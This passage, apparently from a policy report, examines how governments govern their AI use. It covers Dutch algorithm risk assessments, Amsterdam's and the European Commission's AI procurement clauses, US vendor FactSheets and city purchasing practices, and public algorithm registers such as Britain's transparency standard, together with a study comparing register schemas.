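The trials suggest what the Dutch assessment can do when a team has time and a skilled facilitator. The 2024 audit shows how often central government organisations had weighed risks by any method in their normal work. We should not attribute the whole difference to the facilitators, because the volunteers probably cared more about the subject and over half of the trials took place in municipalities, outside central government. Still, the trial teams used a document that had been public since 2021, so a lack of suitable questions is unlikely to be the main reason other agencies had not weighed the risks.

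The time required may not be the main reason either. More than half of 433 systems means at least 217. If five people spent five hours on each, the discussions would take about 5,400 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work, shared among 70 organisations. Preparation and follow-up would add to this, but many of the systems would not need a full assessment. Participants still thought it untenable to complete one for every algorithm that might be high risk. A shortage of available staff may matter more, because each discussion needs a lawyer, a data specialist and a facilitator at the same time, and small organisations may have none of them to spare.

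Several organisations did not feel ready to continue alone and wanted help interpreting the questions, judging how serious an infringement was and keeping the discussion on track. Straatman and colleagues recommend looking into a government-wide pool of trainers, which would give small organisations access to independent facilitators. They also suggest that municipalities with the same algorithm coordinate their assessments. Two towns could share an explanation of how the software works, but each would still have to check whether its own past records were skewed.

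All the participating organisations saw a need for a quick scan to identify which algorithms require the full process. Officials could then spend less time on the transcription tools and more on the fraud scores. But a reluctant team could also use the scan to avoid the entire discussion by giving a few convenient answers at the start. The auditors had already found an incentive to classify systems as low risk. It would therefore be safer for the scan to be completed by a privacy officer or someone else outside the project than by the team that wants to launch the system.

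## Where do AI procurement clauses come from, and what do they achieve?

Officials cannot assess a system properly if its supplier will not explain how it works, and the Dutch passport office had a similar problem with its contractor. Procurement clauses let a public body make this explanation a condition of the sale. The best-documented set began in Amsterdam and became the model for the clauses that the European Commission now offers to public buyers across the EU. American cities also have contract templates, but researchers have looked most closely at a questionnaire that vendors fill in about their own products.

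### From Amsterdam to the European Commission

Amsterdam uses algorithms for tasks such as parking control and handling reports from residents. NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, a post from a European internet research initiative, dates the city's work on standard clauses to late 2019. The European drafts based on those clauses give the year as 2018, so the exact date is uncertain. Many ethical guidelines at the time called for transparency, and the city wanted to specify what a supplier would have to hand over.

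Trade secrets were the main obstacle, so Amsterdam separated two kinds of information. Suppliers must always explain a system's purpose, how they developed it, which categories of data they used and what they did about the risks. They have to reveal source code and other technical details only for an audit or when the city needs those details to explain a decision. For an audit, the City of Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de GIBIT*, a Dutch draft of the clauses, lets the supplier show its source code to an independent expert instead of the city if the supplier pays the extra cost. The city must keep any trade secrets it receives for an audit confidential and normally destroy them afterwards.

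Amsterdam hoped its clauses would inspire a European standard. In 2020 it joined Helsinki, the AI Now Institute and two foundations in asking the European Commission to help develop common requirements for buying algorithmic systems. The Commission's industry department later worked on European clauses with the Dutch law firm Pels Rijcken and several networks of cities, "building on the good practice of the City of Amsterdam", according to CIDOB's *AI Contract clauses for the Procurement of European Public Authorities*.

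Jeroen Naves of Pels Rijcken drafted the European clauses in April 2023 (*Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of artificial intelligence*) and revised them that September (*Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). Both drafts cite Amsterdam's clauses as their basis. Naves also presented *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems* with the manager of Amsterdam's programme (Prinsen and Naves, 2023), and so could learn from the people behind the original clauses as well as from the text. The Commission published the current version in March 2025, after the EU adopted the AI Act.

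In Uruguay, Agesic went looking for a model and used the Canadian questionnaire, whereas Amsterdam promoted its own clauses. The city had much less power than the carmakers in Meyer and Rowan's example, but its clauses were already finished when the Commission became interested.

The wording confirms that the European clauses derive from Amsterdam's. Their audit clause barely differs from the original and still lets the buyer interview the supplier's staff, visit its premises and publish the conclusions. The main addition is the right to a further audit after a substantial modification. The phrase for a supplier that misses a repair deadline, "in default by operation of law", is a literal translation from the Dutch.

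Later drafters also copied mistakes. The European clauses call the buyer the "Public Organisation", but the articles on data ownership refer in several places to "Publication Organisation Data Sets". The misprint appears in the April 2023 version and in both later versions. Another error could cause more trouble because many of the supplier's duties depend on the system's intended purpose. In September 2023 Naves moved the description of that purpose from Annex B to Annex A, but the definition of "Intended Purpose" still refers to Annex B, and the European Commission kept the wrong reference in 2025. A court would probably work out what the parties meant, but a buyer who attaches the clauses without reading them closely will have the same error in its contract.

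### How the right to an explanation changed

The clause on explaining individual decisions changed much more than the audit clause. Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency's system scores a single mother's claim at 86, and the agency stops her payment. Under Amsterdam's clause, the supplier must help the agency tell her which factors mattered most and what change in the input would have changed the outcome. She might learn that her household type raised the score most, and that the same claim from a couple would have scored 71, below the threshold of 80. Her lawyer could use that to argue discrimination.

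The table compares this clause in the Amsterdam draft and the three European versions for high-risk systems. "Standard" means the drafters did not mark the clause as optional, though a buyer may still delete it because all the model clauses are voluntary.

| | Amsterdam | April 2023 | September 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Standard | Optional | Standard | Optional |
| **Content of the explanation** | Main factors and the changes in input that would alter the outcome, unless the parties agree otherwise | Main factors and changes in input | Main factors and changes in input | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
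| **Supplier's duty** | Full cooperation, with a guaranteed result during the contract | Assistance on request | Assistance on request | Assistance on request |
| **Use in legal disputes** | Includes the information needed for objections and appeals | Buyer may use the information in legal proceedings | Buyer may use the information in legal proceedings | Not mentioned |

The first European draft removed some of the protection in Amsterdam's clauses, under which a supplier that cannot produce an explanation has broken the contract, however hard it tried. Under the European versions, a supplier that did its best could argue that it had given the promised assistance.

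In 2025 the Commission replaced the wording on factors and inputs with language that closely follows Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the system. Under the new wording, the agency might tell the claimant that a fraud score had flagged her claim and that the agency stopped the payment until an investigator could check her address. That explanation could be true without revealing that a couple would have scored 71. The 2025 clause has a second optional paragraph that requires the supplier to provide the technical information needed to explain a particular output. A determined agency could still get the comparison this way, but the clause no longer lists it as part of every explanation.

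Aligning a contract with the law can weaken the contract, because the law may require less than the older version did. The audit clause may have stayed as strong as it was because the Act gives buyers no similar right that could replace it.

### What suppliers promise and what buyers fill in

The full version of the 2025 clauses, for high-risk systems, turns many of the Act's requirements into promises to the buyer. Throughout the contract, the supplier must keep its risk management up to date and correct any breach it discovers. It must build the system to record events automatically and let staff override or stop it. The Commission also made two formerly optional duties standard, so the supplier now needs a documented quality management system and must check before delivery that the product complies with the clauses. A buyer can obtain these protections by contract before the Act's postponed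 rules take effect.

Some of the promises would help with the fraud score. The supplier must examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and must document the system's accuracy for the groups the buyer intends to use it on. But unless the contract names single parents as one of those groups, the supplier could report results by age and sex and consider the duty met.

The data clause also assumes that the supplier has full access to the data, and the Commission tells buyers to make other arrangements if only they hold it. Even with full access, the supplier could see that single parents appear often in the agency's investigation records, but only the investigators know that they used to look for single parents. The clause makes the supplier responsible for finding a bias that the agency is better placed to explain.

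The buyer has to describe the system's purpose, data and required accuracy, decide whether each side may reuse the other's data, and specify the measures for transparency and human oversight. The Commission's instructions for these annexes are brief, except in the annex on security, which lists attacks that the supplier may need to guard against, such as tampering with the training data. Price, liability, delivery dates and intellectual property belong in the main contract.

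A light version of the clauses is meant for systems that are not high-risk under the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*, the 2025 text covers transparency, risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity. Sanchez-Graells noted that the 2023 light version had no default clauses on corrective action, registers or audits. An official who had seen only that version would not have known that an audit clause existed.

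The choice of version depends on how the buyer classifies the system, so an agency that gives in to the incentive to classify its system as low risk could also end up with a weaker contract. The Commission's commentary on the 2025 clauses offers some protection against this. Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*, a law firm's summary, reports that the commentary suggests safeguards such as audit mechanisms and registers even where a system poses no clear risk.

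### Who can fill in the blanks

Sanchez-Graells called the 2025 update "really minor" and thought almost all of it concerned references to the Act and small points of clarity. This understates the changes to the explanation clause and the two duties that became standard. But it fairly describes the annexes, which buyers need the most help with, and the accuracy annex is as empty as it was in 2023.

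The more serious objection is that most buyers will accept requirements someone else wrote, possibly the company they are supposed to control. Sanchez-Graells expects them to refer to technical standards, negotiate the annexes with the supplier or ask bidders to propose their own terms. A few highly skilled buyers could write good annexes, but they would probably have devised similar clauses anyway. Sanchez-Graells fears that the clauses will encourage complacency among the rest.

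Readers may be trusting the clauses too much. The Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map*, a guide for lawyers, states that using the high-risk version "ensures alignment with all regulatory requirements". The Commission describes the clauses as a working document, leaves full responsibility with whoever uses them, and does not promise that they ensure compliance.

The drafters say buyers must adapt the text. The Public Buyers Community, the Commission-backed network that commissioned the clauses, introduced the September 2023 version as voluntary and incomplete, and told buyers to decide case by case which parts were sufficient and proportionate. There is good reason to leave the accuracy annex open, because a tool that transcribes meetings and a score used to stop benefit payments need different measures, and any single figure would be wrong for most purchases. However, an open annex does not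 help officials who don't know what to write in it.

For the fraud score, a useful entry might limit false alarms to 5 percent of the single parents whose claims are correct. To test this, the agency would choose 1,000 single parents' claims at random and have investigators check all of them. If 950 claims proved correct and the system had flagged 114 of those, the rate would be 12 percent, and the supplier would be in breach. The choice has to be random because testing the system on the agency's old investigation records would check the score against the same skewed data that produced it. An official would need to know some statistics and something about the agency's history to write this entry.

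Sanchez-Graells recommends investing in a library of well-developed options for each annex. An entry for fraud detection could specify the type of error to measure and the random sample, and let the buyer set the percentage. This would spare small agencies the hardest part of the work. They would still have to choose which groups to check, because investigators may have concentrated on single parents in one country and recent immigrants in another.

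### Little evidence from real tenders

Two files on TenderNed, the Dutch government's procurement portal, show that Amsterdam's clauses have reached bidders. One adds the clauses to the city's purchasing terms for IT, and the other adds them to its general purchasing terms, which the city registered in May 2020. The texts are nearly identical, but the second, the City of Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de AI*, replaces the abbreviation for the IT terms with "AI", which here stands for *algemene inkoopvoorwaarden* ("general purchasing terms"). Both files still label the clauses a draft.

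The files don't show whether the winning supplier accepted the clauses, or whether the city ever demanded an explanation or ordered an audit. NGI reports that several Dutch municipalities, regional governments and agencies were also introducing the clauses and collecting feedback from suppliers, but gives no results.

The evidence for the European versions is weaker still. The Public Buyers Community made the 2023 clauses easier to adopt by translating them into the EU's other official languages, and it promised a note on where buyers could report their experience. But it did not name a tender that had used them. Researchers could collect signed contracts and check what buyers wrote in the accuracy annex. If most wrote "high accuracy" or pasted in the supplier's own figures, that would support Sanchez-Graells's view that suppliers set the requirements.

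### A questionnaire for American vendors

The City of San José, California, founded the GovAI Coalition in November 2023 to help state and local governments manage AI. By August 2025 it had more than 850 member agencies (GovAI Coalition, 2025). It offers them templates, including a general AI policy and two templates for procurement. One of these, the Vendor Agreement, is a contract addendum comparable to the European clauses. It requires suppliers to plan for incidents and fix them, and to give governments a way to monitor and audit the system's performance.

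The other is the AI FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions about a product's design, data, testing and intended use. It builds on model cards, short summaries that developers publish about their models, and on a factsheet that IBM researchers proposed for AI services. An agency can require a completed FactSheet from every bidder or ask for one in an early conversation. The Coalition also publishes completed FactSheets in a registry that agencies can search for products.

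In the European clauses, the buyer fills in the blanks and the supplier promises to meet the requirements. A FactSheet contains the vendor's own answers, which bind the vendor only if the agency makes them part of a contract, and a vendor that expected this would probably write less.

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied what vendors disclose in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, using 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, some of them not public. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored each FactSheet from 1 to 3 on a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, then discussed any disagreements. The scale measures how much a vendor discloses, so a detailed but false answer could score well.

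Vendors scored highest on explaining their product's purpose and limits. Sixteen of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on this, clearly describing, for example, tools that help staff process building permits. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Ten more got the middle score, typically because they named the type of data but not where it came from or whom it represented. One of these FactSheets was for a chatbot trained on public government web pages.

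Answers about performance were no better. Twenty-one FactSheets gave no results, although 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Other vendors reported figures that readers could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor used a public dataset, so an agency could not compare two products even if both reported 90 percent. Many vendors left the field on responsible AI policies blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress.

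### Why vendors write advertisements

Many vendors treated the FactSheet as a chance to attract customers. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product, and another hoped to show how it differed from the competition. In the completed forms, vendors promised to "revolutionize government operations" and offered "always-available, tireless, and patient support". When asked about performance, one vendor reported that its tool cut the time needed to write reports by 70 to 90 percent, which a busy manager would want to know but which doesn't measure whether the reports are correct.

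The Coalition's choices encouraged this. Its public, searchable registry works as a marketplace, and a FactSheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. Vendors gain from submitting one because it has become a first step toward joining the Coalition or selling to its members. But they gain little from answering candidly, because the Coalition checks mainly whether a FactSheet is complete, not whether its answers are accurate or technically sound.

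Some buyers wanted little technical detail. A finance specialist in a small city told Kuehnert and colleagues that the important question was how the product would solve the city's problem. Other public employees did want facts about training data and bias, but both sides acknowledged that agencies might lack the expertise to interpret them.

Vendors also had reasons unrelated to advertising for withholding information. American public records laws can oblige agencies to release what a company sends them, and small firms worried that competitors would learn their methods. Many vendors build on a larger company's model and cannot find out what data it contains. In both cases, a more specific question on the form would still go unanswered. Amsterdam's split between public and confidential information would address the first problem, but no form or clause can make a vendor disclose facts it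 doesn't have.

Kuehnert and colleagues still defend the FactSheet as a way to start a conversation, because an agency can follow up on a vague answer. One vendor wrote that it handled bias through "a mandatory human review process", and a buyer could ask who reviews the output and what they look for. A privacy specialist described a vendor that answered imperfectly but honestly because it trusted the agency not to use the form to catch it out. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should treat the FactSheet as a starting point and add independent audits, pilots or tests. They also advise the Coalition not to base its quality certification on FactSheets alone.

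This defence is plausible and fits the research on routines, which finds that the work around a document matters more than the questions in it. However, the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the gaps. The researchers could count missing performance figures, but they relied mostly on what people told them about the conversations. They also worked in partnership with the Coalition's leaders and volunteered in its meetings, which gave them unusual access and perhaps some sympathy for its aims. A stronger test would follow a group of purchases to see how often agencies asked follow-up questions, and whether the answers changed the contract or stopped the sale.

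It is also unclear how widely agencies use the form. Kuehnert and colleagues describe hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies as users, but they collected 39 FactSheets, and the Coalition counted just over 50 in August 2025. Vendors may have sent others directly to agencies, and might have been franker in those than in the public ones because fewer competitors would see them.

### Purchases that never reach a negotiation

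Someone has to be involved before the purchase to ask a second question. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024 about how their cities buy AI. In a full procurement, a city publishes its requirements, scores the bids, negotiates a contract and manages it. Officials can add AI questions to the scoring and AI clauses to the contract. But the interviews suggested that cities acquire most of their AI in other ways.

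AI tools most often skipped full procurement because of their low price. Cities let employees buy cheap items with a government purchasing card, because a full procurement for every small purchase would waste time and money. This rule treats cost as a measure of risk, which works less well for AI than for office furniture. For example, one employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its developer. In some cities, the IT department learns of such purchases only afterwards.

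Cities also accept donated systems and join contracts that another government has already negotiated (piggybacking). They often do so without reopening the terms, so a city with excellent AI clauses may never get to use them. The GovAI Coalition promotes contract sharing, and its members had submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts by August 2025. Every city that joins a contract containing the Coalition's Vendor Agreement could gain protections it could not have negotiated alone, but piggybacking spreads contracts without protections just as easily.

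Cities can also acquire AI through contracts they signed years earlier. Employees described vendors adding AI features to software already in use, and some cities could not switch them off. One city stopped paying for the video service Zoom because of its AI notetaker, but replacing the software that runs a city's offices would be much harder.

Johnson and colleagues based their conclusion that cities acquire most AI outside the formal process on employees' descriptions, not a count of purchases. They recruited participants through personal contacts, and their sample leans towards large cities. Smaller cities probably have fewer specialists to notice what colleagues buy, so the problem may be worse there. The interviews took place while the Coalition was new, and some cities may have closed these gaps since.

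### Weak bargaining power

Even when a city negotiates, it may not get what it asks for. Vendors refused to fill in FactSheets, to report accuracy for different demographic groups and to reveal whether they would train models on city data, often citing intellectual property. Several employees regretted terms they had accepted before a system's harms became visible. One city had trouble reaching a vendor and then discovered that its contract allowed it only five support calls.

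A copied clause could have helped with the support calls, since a template can include requests that a buyer would otherwise forget to make. But the template gives the vendor no reason to agree to them. A small city that needs a particular product has little leverage over a large software company, wherever its clauses come from.

A city's power to reject a product depended partly on its internal rules. One city required an AI review before any purchase, and its IT director turned down a product when the vendor refused to share basic facts about its model's performance because they were "proprietary". Other cities may have asked equally good questions, but their reviewers could only object to a purchase, not block it, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

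Employees who did get answers often did not know how to use them. One privacy specialist's department asked vendors for a statistical measure of performance but could not tell what value would be acceptable. Several employees wanted clear thresholds, but the existing templates deliberately leave these to each city. European buyers face the same difficulty because the accuracy annex is blank and they must decide what level to require.

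Three of the seven cities had already changed their procurement practices for AI, and cities that used the Coalition's templates generally planned to take only the parts that mattered most to them. This could be sensible adaptation or a way to drop whatever vendors disliked. It is unclear from the interviews which it is, because Johnson and colleagues did not compare the adopted wording clause by clause with the original.

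### What a contract cannot reach

A procurement clause binds a supplier only if the supplier agrees to it as part of the sale. If an employee clicks "accept" on a free tool, the supplier's own terms apply instead of the city's model clause. Consider a hypothetical city that uses 100 AI tools. Employees bought 50 of them on purchasing cards or got them free, 20 came through other governments' contracts, and 10 are features that vendors added to older software. The city negotiated contracts for the remaining 20, but five of those vendors refused the AI clauses. Better wording would then improve the city's protection for only 15 of the 100 tools.

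To control AI tools that formal procurement doesn't cover, a city has to control what its staff may use. Three cities in the interviews had set up separate AI reviews, in which IT specialists assess a tool before anyone acquires it. These reviews can cover free products, and one city built its review into a central purchasing system that caught most requests. The reviews work only if employees submit their requests and reviewers can refuse them. A reviewer could then, for example, stop a caseworker from uploading claimants' interviews to a free transcription service, but could not make the company reveal how it had trained the model.

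## How did public registers of government AI spread, and how alike are they?

A public register can list any AI system a government uses, however the government acquired it, including a free transcription tool that a city's procurement clauses don't cover. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers of algorithms in September 2020. Four years later, there were 75 active registers worldwide, and the African Union was urging its members to adopt them. It is easy to see who borrowed from whom among a few European cities, but registers elsewhere often share little more than the idea of a public list.

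### Two registers with eight entries

The first registers listed few systems. According to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers*, Helsinki listed four chatbots and a system for managing its library's collection. Amsterdam listed automated parking control, a tool that analyses residents' reports about public spaces, and an algorithm that estimates how likely a home is to be an illegal holiday let. Each entry described the system's data, logic and governance, and Cities Today reported that residents could send feedback. The two registers resembled each other because the same Finnish company, Saidot, developed both.

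Within a month, the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the registers in an academic journal, writing that they could help people see AI as an ordinary public utility and that cities would behave better if they knew someone might be watching. In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) replied that seeing AI this way was the danger. If a register shows only chatbots and parking control, readers may conclude that government AI is harmless, and the public debate moves from whether a city should use a system to how it should describe it. They called this "ethics theater", by analogy with security measures that reassure travellers without protecting them.

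Cath and Jansen mostly pointed to what the registers left out. Neither register had an entry on welfare or law enforcement, although the Dutch government had fallen in 2021 over a scandal in which the tax office wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. Amsterdam's entry on parking did not cover the scanning vehicles that private companies operated in the city. Another entry described a crowd-monitoring experiment but not the police's trials of facial recognition in the same places. While Cath and Jansen were preparing their article, the city also removed two entries from the register's homepage without a clear explanation.

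Because of these gaps, a reader could not rely on the registers for a full picture. Cath and Jansen did not study readers, so their work does not establish whether the registers reassured anyone. The city employees they spoke to already knew the register's limits, and Cath and Jansen themselves called it a laudable first step.

They also predicted that the most sensitive systems were unlikely to be added, which has proved partly wrong. By 2024 the Dutch tax administration and the Social Insurance Bank had published their own registers, according to *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, a worldwide survey by Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024). But the survey also cites a Netherlands Court of Audit finding that only 5 percent of the AI systems central government reported to the court that year were in the national register.

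### Who borrowed from the first registers

The Dutch national register is the clearest case of influence. When the House of Representatives called for one, the interior ministry involved Amsterdam from the start because of the city's experience, as officials explain in Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026). In that article the government is praising its own project, and it describes inspiration rather than copied fields, but the ministry and the city agree on the connection. In 2024 Amsterdam's own register had four systems, while the national one had 41 entries from the city. Amsterdam merged its register into the national one in January 2025, partly to save money, and by April 2026 more than 500 organisations had published over 1,300 algorithms in the national register.

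Other cities borrowed more deliberately. In January 2023 the city network Eurocities released a standard set of fields for algorithm registers, which Wray (2023), in *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms*, describes as building on the work of Amsterdam and Helsinki. Barcelona, Rotterdam, Sofia and several other cities wrote the standard, and Eurocities wanted it to be a model that others could copy. The cities did more than translate the earlier registers. They asked what had worked and what had gone wrong, according to the Public Buyers Community's *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms*, and found that some cities cared more about open data and others about citizen participation. This comes closer to learning than most of the borrowing in this field, although the first registers were only about two years old and nobody had measured their effects.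 Registers followed slowly, and in late 2024 Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena listed four from the Eurocities initiative as still under construction.

France passed a disclosure law before Amsterdam published its register. The 2016 Law for a Digital Republic requires certain public bodies to publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use to make decisions about individuals. Nantes and Antibes later published inventories. They may have been obeying the law, following Amsterdam, or both. The legal duty is the safer explanation, because no acknowledgement or shared wording connects their inventories with the Dutch register.

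Chile's first register came from Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. Arriagada and Garrido (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, a companion to the worldwide survey, report that the university's staff took the idea from Open Data's Impact, a New York University collection of case studies on open data rather than AI. The Chilean website also imitates the collection's colours and layout. The team looked for an existing classification to follow when choosing the register's fields, but it had little money and no expert in public administration, and ended up with a structure that one member called "sui generis". The register started with 25 algorithms in 2021. That year the team worked with Chile's Transparency Council, a public body, which used information requests to identify 90 systems. Only 11 had any information available to the public. The council then spent two years on recommendations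 for disclosure. It decided not to make them mandatory and published them in August 2024.

A register can also disappear. Colombia's government had a public dashboard for tracking how AI projects followed an ethical framework, but it has been offline since May 2023 because nobody renewed the software licence.

The United States has far more registers than any other country, mainly because a presidential executive order in December 2020 told federal agencies to prepare inventories of their AI uses, and many agencies put theirs on their own websites. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found 75 active registers, of which 37 were American, 14 Dutch, four French and three Colombian. The United States and the Netherlands accounted for 68 percent of the total, so counting each register as a separate decision to adopt one would greatly overestimate how far the idea had spread. There were no registers in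 Africa, where the African Union had made its recommendation only that July.

### Britain's standard before and after the mandate

The UK government designed a detailed template first and then spent years getting departments to complete it. In 2020 students protested after an algorithm favoured private schools when estimating grades for pupils who could not sit their exams during the pandemic. That September the government's National Data Strategy suggested publishing information about the algorithms that public bodies use.

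Officials then commissioned the research firm BritainThinks to find out what the public wanted to know. Participants thought that as much information as possible should be available on a central website, but they expected journalists and researchers to read it for them. The firm's report, *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, identified potential for only a slight increase in public understanding and trust, and described the subject as one that few people would engage with. The government also consulted other countries that had developed similar standards, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*, which does not name the countries.

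The government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 as a voluntary scheme and piloted it with several organisations. The following June, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Piloting the national algorithmic transparency standard* (2022) listed some unfinished work, including two questions about the routine for completing the template, namely who should do it and at what stage of a project.

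Few departments volunteered, and by February 2024, more than two years after the launch, there were seven records, according to the lawyer Whittaker's *How is AI being used in UK government?*. The government then announced that the standard would be mandatory for all departments, but they published only two more records in the next nine months. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, admitted to the *Guardian* that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough" the need to be transparent about algorithms. Fourteen records appeared on a single day in December.

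| Date | Published records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 7 | Whittaker |
| November 2024 | 9 | Arriagada and Garrido |
| Mid-December 2024 | 23 | Nine earlier records plus the 14 new ones |
| April 2025 | 55 | Think Digital Partners' *Lifting the veil* (2025) |
| Early May 2025 | 59 | Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) |
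| April 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on an OECD website |

Internal approvals caused part of the delay after the mandate. A department had to treat a record like a press release, so its communications, legal and policy staff might all have to approve it before a senior official signed it. Arriagada and Garrido add that the people who requested the information ranked too low to authorise its release. Elena Hess-Rheingans, whose job was to help departments adopt the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit" their records.

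Her team therefore introduced the requirement in phases. It asked each organisation to list every tool that either significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly, and then to write a record for each. In December 2024 the government also published a policy on which organisations and tools the mandate covered. This policy, Kyle's admission and the first large batch of records came within a few weeks of each other. The order alone had clearly not been enough to produce the records, but we cannot tell whether the policy or the admission mattered more, or whether the records were simply ready by then.

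Departments met a target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for all the tools they had identified by March that year. The register may still be incomplete, because the target left out tools that departments had overlooked or adopted after March, as well as those of arm's-length bodies (public organisations partly independent of ministers). The mandate does apply to arm's-length bodies that serve the public directly, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, but English councils can still choose whether to take part.

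### A reputation ahead of its records

The British standard was well known long before departments used it much. Sanchez-Graells, in *Tech fixes for procurement problems?*, called it one of the country's flagship initiatives when it had four published records. In 2024, when it had nine, international experts chose it as one of three registers to study in depth. In May 2025, when there were 59 records, the Government Digital Service described its own standard as "internationally renowned as best practice".

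The OECD identified the British standard as world-leading, and Estonia's government translated it and tried it out under a technology partnership with Britain. The post that reports both gives no dates, so we do not know how many records existed at the time. We also do not know what Estonia kept from the standard. It has its own repository of almost 170 government uses of AI, but the OECD's account of that repository does not mention the British template.

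Praise for the British standard was defensible even though it was little used, because admirers could judge its questions without waiting for answers. The questions were unusually thorough. The latest records that Arriagada and Garrido examined had up to 72 items of information, compared with 17 for each system on the Chilean website. A government that wanted a good list of questions could sensibly have started with the British one. But before 2025 there was almost no evidence on whether officials would complete such a long form or whether anyone would read the result. The little evidence available suggested that most departments would ignore the form unless someone kept asking, so Estonia's decision to run a trial was sensible.

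On its page about progress towards a modern digital government, Britain's Government Digital Service reports that in March 2026 it evaluated the records' effect on public trust and understanding. It says staff analysed published records and gained insights for future work, but it does not give the findings. Analysing the records could show whether they are clear and complete, but finding out whether they increase trust would require asking people who had read them, and preferably comparing their answers with those of people who had not.

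The template continues to change. A fourth version came out in May 2025 with clearer prompts and more room for ready-made tools and general-purpose models. An international group of experts has also reviewed the template as part of a wider project. According to CEIMIA's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, the project's aims include refining the template and publicising guidance.

### Measuring how alike the registers are

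*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) is the most extensive comparison so far. In the summer of 2026, Das and Guha searched for national registers and multi-country collections, and gathered 8,368 records on government AI in 72 countries. The same system can appear in more than one source, so the total is not a count of systems. Britain's register had 133 records that summer and the Dutch one had 1,507.

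Das and Guha compared the registers' schemas, meaning the set of fields in each register. They reduced the schemas to 23 common fields and recorded only whether each register had each one. They then compared every pair using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of fields two registers share divided by the number of different fields they have between them. For example, if one register has 10 fields, another has 12, and they share eight, they have 14 different fields between them and a similarity of 8/14, or 0.57. Identical schemas score 1, and schemas with no fields in common score 0.

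The comparison produced 120 pairs, which matches 16 registers and collections, although the paper's text mentions 17. Similarity scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.85, with a mean of 0.53. Das and Guha found no clear regional groups overall. Chile and Colombia, both in South America, were the most alike, but the next pair, at 0.83, was Mexico's register and the European Commission's Public Sector Tech Watch, a collection of cases from across Europe.

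Much of the mean similarity score of 0.53 comes from five obvious fields that governments could easily have arrived at independently. Every register gave the system's name and the organisation responsible, and nearly all gave its type of technology, a description and its stage of development. The registers had about 12 of the 23 fields on average. By a rough calculation, two registers with 12 fields each, picked at random, would share about six and score around 0.35. If both had the five common fields and the other seven were picked at random, they would share nearly eight and score about 0.47, which is not far below the actual mean.

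Registers differed most on the fields that would help someone challenge a decision. By Das and Guha's count, only the American inventory had a field for appeals, only the French and Dutch registers had one for the legal basis, and only the French and American ones had one for external evaluation. If the hypothetical benefits agency's fraud score stopped a claimant's payment, the claimant could find the system's name in any of these registers, but almost none has a field for explaining how to appeal.

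The score also depends on how many fields each register has. Argentina's register had five of the 23 fields and the American inventory had 21. Even if the American inventory included all five Argentine fields, the pair would score only 5/21, or 0.24. A government that borrowed the core of a long register and dropped the rest would therefore get a low similarity score with its source.

### Did registers from the same period copy each other?

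If governments were copying the latest designs, registers adopted around the same time should be more alike. Das and Guha found a difference in that direction, but it was not statistically significant. The 82 pairs of registers adopted within two years of each other had a mean similarity of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for the 38 pairs adopted further apart. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they shuffled the adoption years among the registers many times, and about 18 percent of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large (p = 0.184).

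This is weak evidence against copying. The comparison excluded city registers, where the evidence of borrowing is clearest, including those of Amsterdam, Helsinki and the cities behind the Eurocities standard. It also covered only 16 registers. The 120 pairs they form are not independent, because each register appears in 15 of them, so the comparison could easily miss a modest tendency to copy.

Coding fields as present or absent also removes the details that best reveal copying. Das and Guha combined "human review required", "human intervention" and "human involved in the final decision" into one field, which makes sense for comparing topics but hides who used whose wording. This method would have counted Uruguay's odd question about gender as an ordinary field and missed the misprint that survived three versions of the European procurement clauses.

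In the timing test, some copying would even count as evidence against copying. If a government adopted the 2021 British template word for word in 2026, the two registers would have a similarity of 1, but they would raise the average for the distant pairs because they are five years apart. Revisions could also hide copying. Das and Guha compared schemas as they found them in 2026, so two governments might have started with the same form and changed it since.

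At least one of Das and Guha's results also looks doubtful. They count only the Dutch and American registers as including questions about risks, but the Open Government Partnership and the OECD both describe a section on risks and mitigations in the British records. The British records are separate web pages with no spreadsheet to download, which may explain the omission. Correcting it would change Britain's score against each of the other 15.

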